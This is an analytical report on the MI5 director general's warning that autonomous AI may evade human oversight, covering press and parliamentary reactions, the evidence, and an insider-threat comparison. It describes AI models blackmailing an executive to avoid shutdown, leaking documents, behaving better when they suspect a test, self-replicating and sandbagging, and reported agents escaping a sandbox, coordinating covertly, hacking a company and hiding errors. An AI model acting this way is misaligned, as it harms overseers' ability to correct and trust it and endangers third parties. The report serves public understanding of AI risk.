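McCallum spoke positively about MI5's own use of AI in all three years. He talked about searching audio in 2023, finding threats in large amounts of information in 2024, and searching images and messages in 2025. Each time, he also stressed that the service used AI properly, with words such as "lawfully", "ethically" and "responsibly". He never presented AI as purely a danger, so when he called himself, on the whole, a tech optimist in 2025, it was consistent with his earlier remarks.

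He was also reluctant to make predictions. In 2023 he declined to forecast that deepfakes would feature in the election, but said MI5 had a duty to consider the possibility. In 2025 he said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that people would expect MI5 to be thinking about the years ahead. Both times he argued that an intelligence service should prepare for some dangers before it can say whether they will happen.

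But the 2023 warning was easier to check because it was tied to an election. After July 2024, researchers could examine whether deepfakes had affected the campaign. McCallum gave no date or event for autonomous AI, so a year without incident could not count as evidence against his warning.

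## How did journalists and AI safety commentators read the passage?

Most journalists treated the AI passage as a small part of a speech about spies and terrorists. Two news agencies, Reuters and the Press Association (PA), ran separate stories on it, which other outlets reprinted. Campaigners and politicians later cited McCallum's words in Parliament, mostly to support demands he had not made. Hardly anyone who works on AI safety seems to have published a close analysis of what he said.

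### Coverage on the day

The main story on 16 October was China. The month before, prosecutors had dropped charges against two men accused of providing information to China. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Director of Public Prosecutions, Stephen Parkinson, blamed government officials for refusing to testify that China had been a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences.

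McCallum could hardly avoid the subject. BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reported that he was understood to have changed his speech to reflect the collapse of the case and the synagogue attack in Manchester. When journalists asked about the case afterwards, he said he was "frustrated" when opportunities to prosecute such activity came to nothing. With a political row to report, most of them left AI until the end or left it out:

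- **BBC.** AI got one sentence, 28 words in a report of about 800. The sentence credits McCallum with saying that AI brings "immense" benefits, although his word was "real".
- **CNN.** Paton Walsh (2025), in *'A new era'*, gave AI the last two paragraphs, or 84 of about 560 words. That is a larger share than AI had in the speech itself.
- **Associated Press (AP).** The row over the spy case supplied the headline for Associated Press' *MI5 chief says China is a security threat to UK* (2025). The Washington Times used AI to help condense AP's reporting into eight points, and McCallum's AI warning came last. A summary is only an indirect guide to how much space AP gave it.
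- **Reuters.** AI does not appear at all in the copy of the agency's main story in The Algemeiner's *UK Facing Growing Threat From Russia, Iran, and Terrorists, MI5 Chief Says* (2025). The Algemeiner, an American Jewish newspaper, shared the byline and may have shortened the text, and Reuters covered AI in a separate article.

MI5 had encouraged this order of priorities by releasing the text of the speech with an introduction that mentions terrorism investigations and state threats but not AI.

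The BBC, CNN and The Washington Times all included McCallum's remark that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. All three left out that he was talking about autonomous systems, though a few extra words would have been enough to explain this. Their readers learned that the head of MI5 was worried about AI, which was not very new, but missed the idea that an AI system might escape human control.

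The omission makes CNN's version slightly confusing. Paton Walsh quoted McCallum on terrorists who use AI for propaganda and weapons research, then on Hollywood, and then on AI that may never "mean" us harm. Without the sentence in between, a reader would naturally assume the harm comes from terrorists using AI, and it would be unclear why McCallum mentions whether the AI itself means harm.

### The two stories about AI

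Reuters and PA both quoted McCallum accurately on autonomous systems. The differences are in the words their journalists put around the quotations. The table compares the main phrases from the Reuters story (carried by Insurance Journal) and the PA story (carried by The Independent) with the speech.

| Agency | Its phrase | What McCallum said | Does the speech support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | AI "could one day pose a security threat" | "potential future risks" | Yes, though he said "risks" |
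| Reuters | A "Terminator" future | He named no film | No |
| PA | "potential risk" | "potential future risks" | Yes |
| PA | "out-of-control AI" | Systems that "may evade human oversight and control" | Yes, if it means beyond human control and not frenzied |
| PA | "rogue" AI systems | AI "may never 'mean' us harm" | Only partly, because "rogue" suggests rebellion |
| PA | Spies "have begun work on tackling" the risk | "scope out" and "We're on the case" | Work had begun, but "tackling" is too strong |

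Reuters carefully included both the warning and McCallum's statement that he was not predicting anything from science fiction in its opening sentence. But its next paragraph brought up *The Terminator*, a comparison it attributed to unnamed technology leaders, and described the film as the story of an AI system that becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity. Anyone who read only those two paragraphs would have been left with the idea of human extinction, which McCallum had not described.

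Reuters' comparison with *The Terminator* also brings in self-awareness, which McCallum never mentioned. If an AI system can do harm without "meaning" to, it presumably doesn't need to be self-aware. In Reuters' defence, McCallum had raised Hollywood himself, and *The Terminator* is probably the film most of his audience thought of.

McCallum's line "We're on the case" supports PA's claim that spies had "begun work", but PA's readers could not see this because its quotations stopped just before that line. PA's word "tackling" is harder to defend, because McCallum had promised only to scope out the problem. PA's readers could easily have imagined officers already hunting for rogue programs.

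PA supplies newspapers and broadcasters across Britain, so its wording appeared in several outlets. LBC, a talk radio station, published the same story under the same headline as The Independent, "MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI". The next day, the Western Daily Press published *MI5 looking at risk from out-of-control AI* (2025), leaving "potential" out of the headline, perhaps to shorten it.

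### How the warning changed in retelling

Other publishers changed the meaning more seriously. The Greek news site Protothema published *Warning from British intelligence on AI* (2025), an English article that closely follows the Reuters story. According to its headline, AI "can escape" human oversight and control, whereas McCallum had said that some future systems "may" do so. The body of the article keeps that uncertainty, but someone who read only the headline would think MI5 was describing something AI could already do. The article also reports him as saying that Britain must "overcome" the next frontier, when he had spoken of scoping it out.

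A policy database, by contrast, made the warning sound more ordinary. *MI5 Warning on Autonomous AI Threats* (2026) keeps autonomy in its title, but its summary emphasises the possible use of such systems by hostile states and others. It then lists four dangers, starting with cyber attacks and espionage and ending with systems operating beyond human control. The compilers marked the entry "Verified" and added that such warnings made the absence of binding AI safety laws "even more striking", an opinion that readers could easily mistake for McCallum's.

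The Prompt Circuit, a small AI newsletter, missed the warning about autonomous AI entirely. It said McCallum's bigger concern was AI's ability to distort the truth faster than laws could catch up, and it mentioned deepfakes, which do not appear in the 2025 speech. Its account is much closer to what he said at Stanford in 2023.

The database and the newsletter are minor publications and probably had few readers, but they made a more extreme version of the BBC and CNN's mistake. They turned a warning about AI systems into one about people who use them. Misuse is easier to explain than loss of control, and readers already know about hackers and faked videos. A journalist explaining loss of control has to describe an AI agent first, and McCallum had given no example to use.

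### Campaigners

The best-documented responses from AI safety groups are in parliamentary papers. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, quoted McCallum in evidence on a bill to improve the cyber security of essential services. It argued that under the bill companies would have to report incidents according to their scale, such as the number of users affected or the length of a disruption, so an AI system's completely new kind of failure might be recorded as an ordinary fault and could happen again elsewhere.

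The group wanted new kinds of AI failure to count as significant in themselves, and AISI to receive the technical details within 72 hours. It also said operators of essential services should be able to shut down a compromised AI system and keep their services running without it. These proposals were far more specific than anything McCallum had said.

However, his words gave the proposals little support. He had not discussed incident reports, power stations or hospitals, and the group's technical evidence came from AISI and other researchers. PauseAI UK also joined his sentence about autonomous systems to his remark about recklessness with an ellipsis that removed more than 80 words, including the Hollywood disclaimer, his warning about hype and his description of himself as a tech optimist. The shortened version keeps "potential future" and "may", so it is not false, but it makes him sound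 much more alarmed than he did in the speech.

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligent AI, had more influence on how politicians used the passage. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would outperform people at every mental task. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech for a January 2026 Lords debate on McCallum's warning. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) credited the organisation with having "spearheaded" two House of Lords debates. lgonza and a co-author declared a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

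ControlAI says it began approaching British politicians in December 2024, with about three policy advisers and no contacts. The campaign already had its argument when McCallum spoke ten months later, but he gave it a useful quotation. By May 2026, 125 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed its statement on the danger of extinction.

Campaigners did not always use the quotation. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, less than eight weeks after the speech, and thanked people from PauseAI for their help. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, he listed escape from human control among the dangers. He quoted the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in support, but did not mention McCallum in his opening speech.

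That was a reasonable choice. These scientists have spent their careers on AI and can explain why they are worried, whereas McCallum had offered little explanation. He was useful to campaigners because he came from outside the field.

### The House of Lords

The 52-minute debate on McCallum's warning took place on 8 January 2026. According to the full transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Fairfax included McCallum's phrase with its qualifications in his formal question, but in his speech he shortened it and moved to human extinction in the next sentence. He then asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban, none of which McCallum had asked for. Fairfax also recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which by his account an AI does not let people pull the plug, though McCallum had taken care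 to distance his warning from Hollywood films.

Only five of the thirteen speakers mentioned the head of MI5. Baroness Harding referred to fears of AI getting out of control "expressed by the head of MI5 no less", and proposed an inquiry like the one that settled British rules on embryo research in the 1980s. Viscount Camrose took the warning as a sign that AI was advancing faster than expected. Both relied more on McCallum's position than on anything he had explained. His position is good evidence that security officials took the problem seriously, but it adds little to the case that an AI system will escape, because he cited no secret intelligence or research of his own.

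Baroness Foster came closest to McCallum's point. She distinguished intentional harm from "unintentional or reckless harm", which she thought would be harder to detect and regulate. But she too applied his word "reckless" to superintelligence, which he had not mentioned.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, told peers that the warning had not been about panic or science fiction and "focused on responsibility". The first point is fair, but the second is Leong's own interpretation, since McCallum had not said who would be responsible for controlling such systems. Leong then described AISI's work, including a fund of up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable.

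Other members of both Houses used the warning in written questions and short exchanges:

- In November 2025, answering a question about McCallum's remarks, Hanson wrote that the Home Office was working with partners to make sure AI systems follow "human values and operator intent". He was treating the warning as partly about alignment, a subject McCallum had not named.
- In December, an MP copied McCallum's phrase about autonomous systems into a question without naming him. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it deserved "close attention". He also said that AISI was tracking the abilities an AI system would need to evade control.
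- In January 2026, Earl Russell told the Lords that McCallum had warned of harm from autonomous systems "that are free of human oversight". This removes "potential" and "may", and suggests that such systems already exist. Russell went on to mention a cyber espionage campaign in which people had used AI, which is misuse.
- Four days later, Lord Hunt quoted the phrase in full. The exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that he placed it beside AISI's much stronger description of a worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The minister, Baroness Lloyd, responded to the point about AISI and did not mention MI5.

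The House of Lords Library briefing for the January debate contains the most careful reading of the passage. It prints the whole passage, from "scope out" to "We're on the case", including every disclaimer. It adds that experts disagree about when, "if ever", AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. Peers had the briefing, but most still talked about superintelligence.

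The briefing also summarises proposals from research organisations such as RAND. RAND's report on loss of control emergencies came out in July 2025, three months before McCallum's speech, so it could not have been a response to him.

### Doubts about hype and priorities

The passage itself drew little published criticism, and nobody in the January debate disagreed with McCallum by name. Some peers and MPs questioned the wider worry about AI escaping control, and their objections also apply to his warning.

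Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, told the Lords there was "a great deal of hype" around artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. She said a growing number of experts doubted whether today's language models could lead to it. McCallum had also mentioned hype, and his warning does not depend on general intelligence. The imaginary agent that copies itself to keep a website running needs only to be able to rent servers and move files.

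Bennett was more concerned about resilience. That week a power failure in Berlin had cut off 45,000 households and four hospitals, and many had no electricity from Saturday until Wednesday. Her priority was a good one, because backup power and spare data links help whatever causes the failure. They would also limit the damage if an AI system disrupted a service, but they would not help anyone find or stop the system.

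Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, disagreed about the cause. She said AI would evade human control because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible or able to intervene in time, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". She gave the example of government departments that rely on American technology companies and cannot inspect their systems or easily switch to another supplier.

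Kidron's objection is the most useful, because McCallum did not discuss the companies and officials who decide how much power to give an AI system. But a system can be both clever and badly supervised. The website agent can escape only if it is capable enough to copy itself and the company has given it a payment card that nobody checks. Kidron's remedies, such as independent audits and the ability to leave a supplier, would reduce the risk from bad supervision, but they would do less about an agent that behaves well whenever an auditor is watching.

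In the December debate, Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued that AI mostly makes existing harms quicker and easier. "There are not new harms," he said, and he wanted the government to regulate how people use AI. He described current systems as technology that takes a question and gives an answer. That description fits faked images and fraud, but not agents. Earlier in the debate, Mohamed had described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the AI model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work on its own. This was misuse, because people had chosen the targets, but the system was doing more than answering questions.

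Another objection was that fears about national security distract from harms that AI is already causing. Many MPs in that debate talked about chatbots that give children dangerous advice, sexual deepfakes and the use of writers' work without payment. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, complained that the government had shifted the AI Security Institute's focus from bias and discrimination to security. He did not mention McCallum, but the MI5 chief's praise for the institute might well have added to his concern.

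MI5 has no role in copyright or children's chatbots, so its interest in autonomous AI takes nothing away from the regulators who deal with those subjects. The objection is stronger for AISI, which has to divide a limited number of researchers between risks. McCallum's speech did not settle how AISI should divide them, since he had not said how likely or serious the danger was.

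## How strong was the evidence for loss of control when he spoke, and how strong is it now?

By October 2025, experiments had shown that AI systems would sometimes act against the people in charge of them, but experts agreed that no system could yet escape human control. The evidence is much stronger now. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of a test environment and hacked another company. There is still no public case of an AI system staying out of control for long once people tried to stop it.

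### What the government had already said

British ministers had been talking about loss of control for two years before McCallum did. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They thought the most capable models could do serious or even catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". McCallum's point that AI might cause harm without meaning to was already part of an international agreement.

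The signatories also said they were concerned because people did not fully understand what these models could do, which made the risks hard to predict. McCallum did not give this reason.

According to the House of Lords Library, the government set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to coordinate work on AI risks, including loss of control. The government's February 2024 guidance told regulators that, however safe or autonomous an AI system was, it was "vital to be able to intervene in its operations". The government also commissioned the RAND study of loss of control emergencies.

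Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, made the strongest statement eight months before McCallum's speech, in a speech the government published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Kyle said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic". He expected new risks from systems acting as autonomous agents, and called it "almost certain" that AI capabilities would keep improving. "Almost certain" is the top term on the intelligence analysts' yardstick, though Kyle may not have been using it in that sense in a speech.

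Kyle and McCallum both talked about "oversight and control", and both said the risks were too important to ignore. Only Kyle said how bad the outcome would be, so McCallum, the head of MI5, was the more cautious of the two.

In the same speech, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its scientists would not decide what counted as bias or discrimination, but he kept loss of control in their remit, saying they wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". In a written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described the new name as a better fit for the priorities the team had always had. He repeated his warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" but left out the sentence about catastrophe, perhaps only because the statement was shorter.

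AISI's work shows that the subject survived the change of name. In May 2025, techUK (2025) reported that its autonomous systems team had recently published a way to measure whether AI systems can copy themselves without help. The House of Lords Library describes two other teams that work on the problem:

- The control team designs and tests ways of stopping an AI system that is trying to undermine the people supervising it. For example, a second AI system might monitor the first and pass anything suspicious to a person.
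- The alignment team pays for outside research. It particularly wants methods that need little human supervision, because people will not be able to check everything that more capable systems do.

The fund of up to £15 million that Lord Leong later described to peers dates from July 2025, so it was also in place before McCallum spoke.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, three months before the warning, does not mention AI systems escaping human control. It examines 26 long-term dangers to the country, including AI. Its four pages on AI cover biased decisions, disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud, job losses and a possible arms race between countries, and say that AI progress could outpace safety measures. The analysis also says that the National Security Strategy, published in June, highlighted "serious and novel security risks" from AI, a phrase broad enough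 to include almost any threat.

The gap is surprising because the document was meant for slow, uncertain problems that do not suit the National Risk Register's two-year and five-year horizons. A hospital manager or power company using it to plan would have prepared for criminals with better AI tools, but not for an AI system that nobody was directing.

McCallum's warning was therefore new in that a security service had included the danger in its own public account of threats to the country. A Cabinet minister had already said something similar, in stronger words, at a major security conference.

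### The evidence in October 2025

Loss of control requires an AI system that is able to escape human control and behaves in a way that leads it to do so. In 2025 the evidence about behaviour was better than the evidence about ability.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and commissioned by 30 countries, was the most authoritative source on whether AI systems could undermine human control. It found broad agreement that existing systems could not, but also that some had "begun to display rudimentary versions" of the abilities they would need, as quoted by the House of Lords Library.

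Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. Some thought it was implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. They could not settle this by testing the models available then, because it depended on how quickly future systems would improve and whether those systems would use their abilities against people. The damage was just as uncertain, since it would depend on what a system had access to. An agent that can move money or operate weapons could do far more harm than one that can only edit documents.

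Bengio's team published an update in October 2025, the month of McCallum's speech. AI systems had become better at solving problems step by step, and the experts thought this would make them harder to monitor and control. But they still thought current systems were incapable of undermining human control. McCallum's wording ("potential", "future" and "may") matched this quite closely and did not go beyond it.

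The best-known evidence on AI behaviour came from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in June 2025. The House of Lords Library cites a version dated 16 October 2025, the day of McCallum's speech.

The researchers tested 16 models from several companies in simulated businesses. Each model got a harmless goal, access to company emails and permission to send messages without asking anyone. In some tests the company was about to replace the model, in others the company's new plans conflicted with the model's goal, and in others both happened.

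In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was going to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some other models did it far less often.

In another scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the leaking almost stopped. This suggests that these pressures caused the leaking. Telling models not to do such things reduced the bad behaviour but did not eliminate it.

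Lynch and colleagues compared this behaviour to an insider threat, because the model already had legitimate access and used it against its employer.

The main objection is that the scenarios were contrived. No real company is likely to give an AI system control of its email, let it learn that it is about to be shut down, and leave proof of an affair in the same inbox. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few options besides failing at their goal or doing harm, and that they had put the important facts so close together that the models may have treated them as a hint. They had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

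One of their results makes the objection harder to assess. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If the model had been playing along with an obviously fictional story, we might expect the opposite. But a model's stated beliefs are not a reliable guide to why it acted.

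The gap is also a problem for anyone who relies on tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results may be weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

The study is much weaker evidence of ability. A model that sends a threatening email to an imaginary executive has not shown that it could survive a real shutdown, because the executive's colleagues could still have switched it off. So by October 2025 there was decent evidence that AI systems would resist human decisions under pressure, but very little that they could do so successfully.

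### Tests and reviews since the speech

The AI Security Institute (AISI) added some evidence two months later, in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced AI systems. The success rate on simplified self-replication tasks, which cover steps a system would need to take to copy itself onto other computers, rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

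This is a big increase, but AISI had tested the steps separately and under simplified conditions. A real system would have to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing, and AISI did not think current models could do that. If a system needed five steps and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. With a 90% chance at each, it would succeed about 59% of the time, so further progress on individual tasks could make a large difference quite suddenly.

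AISI also looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. Models could sandbag when researchers told them to, but AISI found no sign of them doing it unprompted.

The next full review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. The experts still thought that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though these systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so Anthropic's result with Claude was not unique to one experiment.

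By September 2026, alignment problems were affecting which models companies released. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

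OpenAI found the problem and held the model back, which is how testing is supposed to work. But one of the world's leading AI companies had still built a more capable model that was worse at staying within limits. Three weeks earlier, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) had released a letter about an Astra model that was already in use. The senator wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged the model would be "less monitorable and more prone to attempting to evade monitoring". That is a critic's paraphrase, but if it is accurate, the company had told its customers to expect some of the behaviour McCallum had described as a future risk.

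In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July that year. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

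METR's review is the best reason for calm, but it is also a good reason to take McCallum's warning seriously. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, it will probably grow as they improve.

### OpenAI's rogue agents

The most important new evidence came from an incident at OpenAI rather than an experiment on loss of control. In July 2026, the company disclosed that one of its AI systems had gone rogue during testing (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that several agents had escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

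More details came out over the summer. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, cites a Politico story whose headline says the models "roamed the internet for 4 days and staged a second attack". The letter also describes a model that got onto the internet after being told it had no access, and attributes this partly to a misconfiguration and partly to the model's ability to exploit a security flaw.

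Theo Bearman, who used to lead work on AI regulation in the British government's technology department, called the OpenAI incident "a quintessential warning shot", according to Common Dreams. The description is reasonable because the agents acted together, nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face, and the victim was a real company, whereas every victim in the Anthropic study was fictional.

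But human error also played a large part. After OpenAI answered Casar's questions, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote in a second letter that the response revealed "significant security errors" by OpenAI and its software suppliers, including improper sandboxing. A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside. If the sandbox was badly built, the agents' escape is weaker evidence of their ability than it appears. These errors fit Baroness Kidron's argument that AI evades control because people design systems badly.

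OpenAI's mistakes don't fully explain the incident, because the agents still had to exploit the openings those mistakes left. An ordinary business using AI agents could easily make similar mistakes, since even OpenAI made them despite its money and expertise.

More cases followed:

- In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked the minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough.
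- On 9 September, the letter from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal referred to the hijacking of a German website. Researchers investigating it had suggested that OpenAI knew by June and took steps to cut off access. The senator asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.
- On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of what CBS News, in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, quoted it as calling "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. They included models that hid errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). OpenAI was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
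- On 6 October, Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive expected further disclosures, though none as severe as those already public.

A week later, on 13 October 2026, OpenAI had to answer questions from MPs at the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's first hearing on AI safety. McCallum gave his next threat update the same day. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists Tom Duff Gordon as OpenAI's witness. Lynch, the lead researcher on the Anthropic study, had appeared an hour earlier.

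According to Constantin's *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026), OpenAI told MPs "I cannot assure the committee" about rogue AI, and said that more incidents might come to light. This is consistent with Altman's statement that the remaining cases were less severe, because he could only speak for the ones OpenAI had found. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act.

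By November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was describing loss of control as something that had begun to happen, at least on a small scale. In the summary of *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it wrote that AI agents had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards". It listed mandatory incident reporting and independent checks on companies' safety claims among the gaps in British rules. Those gaps also affect the evidence, because much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from OpenAI, and a company that disclosed nothing would look safer whether or not its models behaved any better.

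In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, 33% of the security professionals surveyed expected AI to be beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. This shows what they believe, but it is not evidence about AI systems. The survey also came out only weeks after the OpenAI incident, which may have been on their minds.

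### Which parts of the warning had support?

McCallum's phrase "may evade human oversight and control" combines two claims. A system evades oversight when people do not see what it is doing, and evades control when they cannot stop it. An agent can evade oversight without evading control, for example if it hides a mistake but an engineer later finds out and switches the agent off.

| Claim | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
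|---|---|---|
| AI systems may evade oversight | Supported by tests, many of them contrived | Supported by real incidents, including hidden errors and unsanctioned communication between agents |
| AI systems may evade control | Experts agreed that current systems could not do it, and disagreed about future ones | Agents have escaped a test environment, but there is no public case of people trying and failing to stop one for long |
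| They may do harm without a hostile person directing them | Simulated harm only | Agents hacked a real company |

McCallum's warning that AI systems may evade human oversight was better supported from the start than his warning that they may evade human control, and the incidents of 2026 have largely confirmed it. He described evading oversight as a potential future risk, but it became a current one within a year.

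The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closest to loss of control while they were on the internet, but it is still uncertain whether control was lost, because that depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. It was a serious security failure if staff were watching and could have stopped the agents at any moment, but a real loss of control, though a short one, if nobody realised there was anything to stop. The logs would help establish which it was. Casar had asked OpenAI to release them, and in September he complained that it still had not.

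## Why would a counter-intelligence service raise the risk?

McCallum gave only a short reason. AI was improving so quickly, he said, that "you would expect" organisations like MI5 to be thinking about how to defend the country in the years ahead. That is a reason for somebody in government to think about autonomous AI, but it doesn't explain why a service that catches spies and terrorists should do so.

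The law that defines MI5's job and McCallum's remarks about foresight are on record. MI5 has not published the internal advice behind the speech, so any fuller answer is partly guesswork. The comparison between an AI system and a disloyal employee is an inference from the kind of work MI5 does, and so is the suspicion that the service wanted attention.

### MI5's job in law

Section 1 of the *Security Service Act 1989* makes "the protection of national security" MI5's function, and "in particular" protection against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the activities of agents of foreign powers, and "actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy" by political, industrial or violent means.

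The Act introduces its list of threats with "in particular", which makes them examples, so MI5 does not have to fit autonomous AI under one of them. A danger that is not on the list can still fall within MI5's function if it is serious enough to threaten national security, a term that section 1 does not define. McCallum therefore needed no change in the law to start thinking about AI systems that nobody controls.

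But every threat on the list requires human actors. Spies, terrorists and saboteurs act on purpose, an agent of a foreign power works for a government, and the item on democracy depends on what somebody intended. If an AI agent managing part of the electricity grid cut off a city because its developers had specified its goal badly, the damage might look just like sabotage, but nobody would have intended it.

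MI5's two other functions also involve people. One is to protect the country's economic well-being against "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands". An AI system is not a person, and it might be running in Britain. The other is to help the police and the National Crime Agency prevent and detect serious crime. Parliament added that function in 1996, so it can extend MI5's job, but it has not added anything about AI.

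The Act left McCallum free to raise the subject, but that doesn't explain why he chose to. Pandemics can also threaten national security, and he did not devote part of his speech to them.

### The comparison with an insider

A better explanation may be that an AI system that evades oversight resembles the people MI5's counter-intelligence officers already look for, who have legitimate access, appear trustworthy and conceal what they are doing. McCallum did not make this comparison in 2025, so linking it to his warning is an inference, but two British researchers had made the comparison earlier that year.

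Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer set it out in January 2025 in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for a London defence and security think tank. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, developed the argument at length three months later. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest replacing "person" with "entity". The reasoning then goes like this:

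1. An organisation gives an employee access to things it values, such as data, money or buildings. It gives an AI agent passwords, software and perhaps a budget.
2. The employee is already past the locks and firewalls that keep strangers out, and knows how the organisation works. So is the agent, and it may have read far more of the organisation's files.
3. A capable insider behaves normally while anyone is watching. An AI system that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would be just as hard to spot.
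4. Checking people when they join is therefore not enough, and good employers keep checking them afterwards. For an AI system, this means testing it before use and monitoring it once it is at work.

NPSA's current terms make it easier to compare an AI agent to an insider. Until 2023 it defined an insider as someone who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It now uses "insider" for anyone with authorised access or inside knowledge, and "insider threat" for the few who pose a heightened risk. NPSA said its old definition did not separate those few from everyone else. If the new definition covered software, an AI agent would be an insider as soon as it had authorised access, whatever its aims, and people would have to watch its behaviour to find out whether it was an insider threat.

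The comparison also fits McCallum's point that AI may never "mean" us harm. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that the American government's definition of an insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". A careless clerk who sends a secret file to the wrong address counts, and so could an AI agent that does the same.

Martin and Mercer compared human and AI insiders on several characteristics. The table shows five of them.

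| Characteristic | Human insider | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Knows that the action is forbidden and could do harm | The behaviour may come from its design or instructions, or be something nobody foresaw |
| Outside influence | A foreign state or criminal group may direct or coerce them | Someone may steer it with hidden instructions or tampered training data |
| Concealment | Can stay hidden for years | Works faster than people, and its training data probably includes every known insider case |
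| Timing | Usually turns after joining | May be faulty before anyone deploys it, or change afterwards |
| Access | Tends to build up over the years | Often wide from the start, because its job is to process large volumes of data |

The comparison between AI models and employees held up better on timing than Martin and Mercer expected. Some employees turn against an organisation just before they leave. Martin and Mercer saw no obvious parallel in AI, because current models were not self-aware and so were unlikely to become hostile just because someone planned to decommission them. Two months later, Lynch and his colleagues published a study of a simulated company, in which models facing replacement blackmailed an executive. The scenarios were contrived, but the models behaved as a comparison with resentful employees would have predicted.

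### Where the comparison fails

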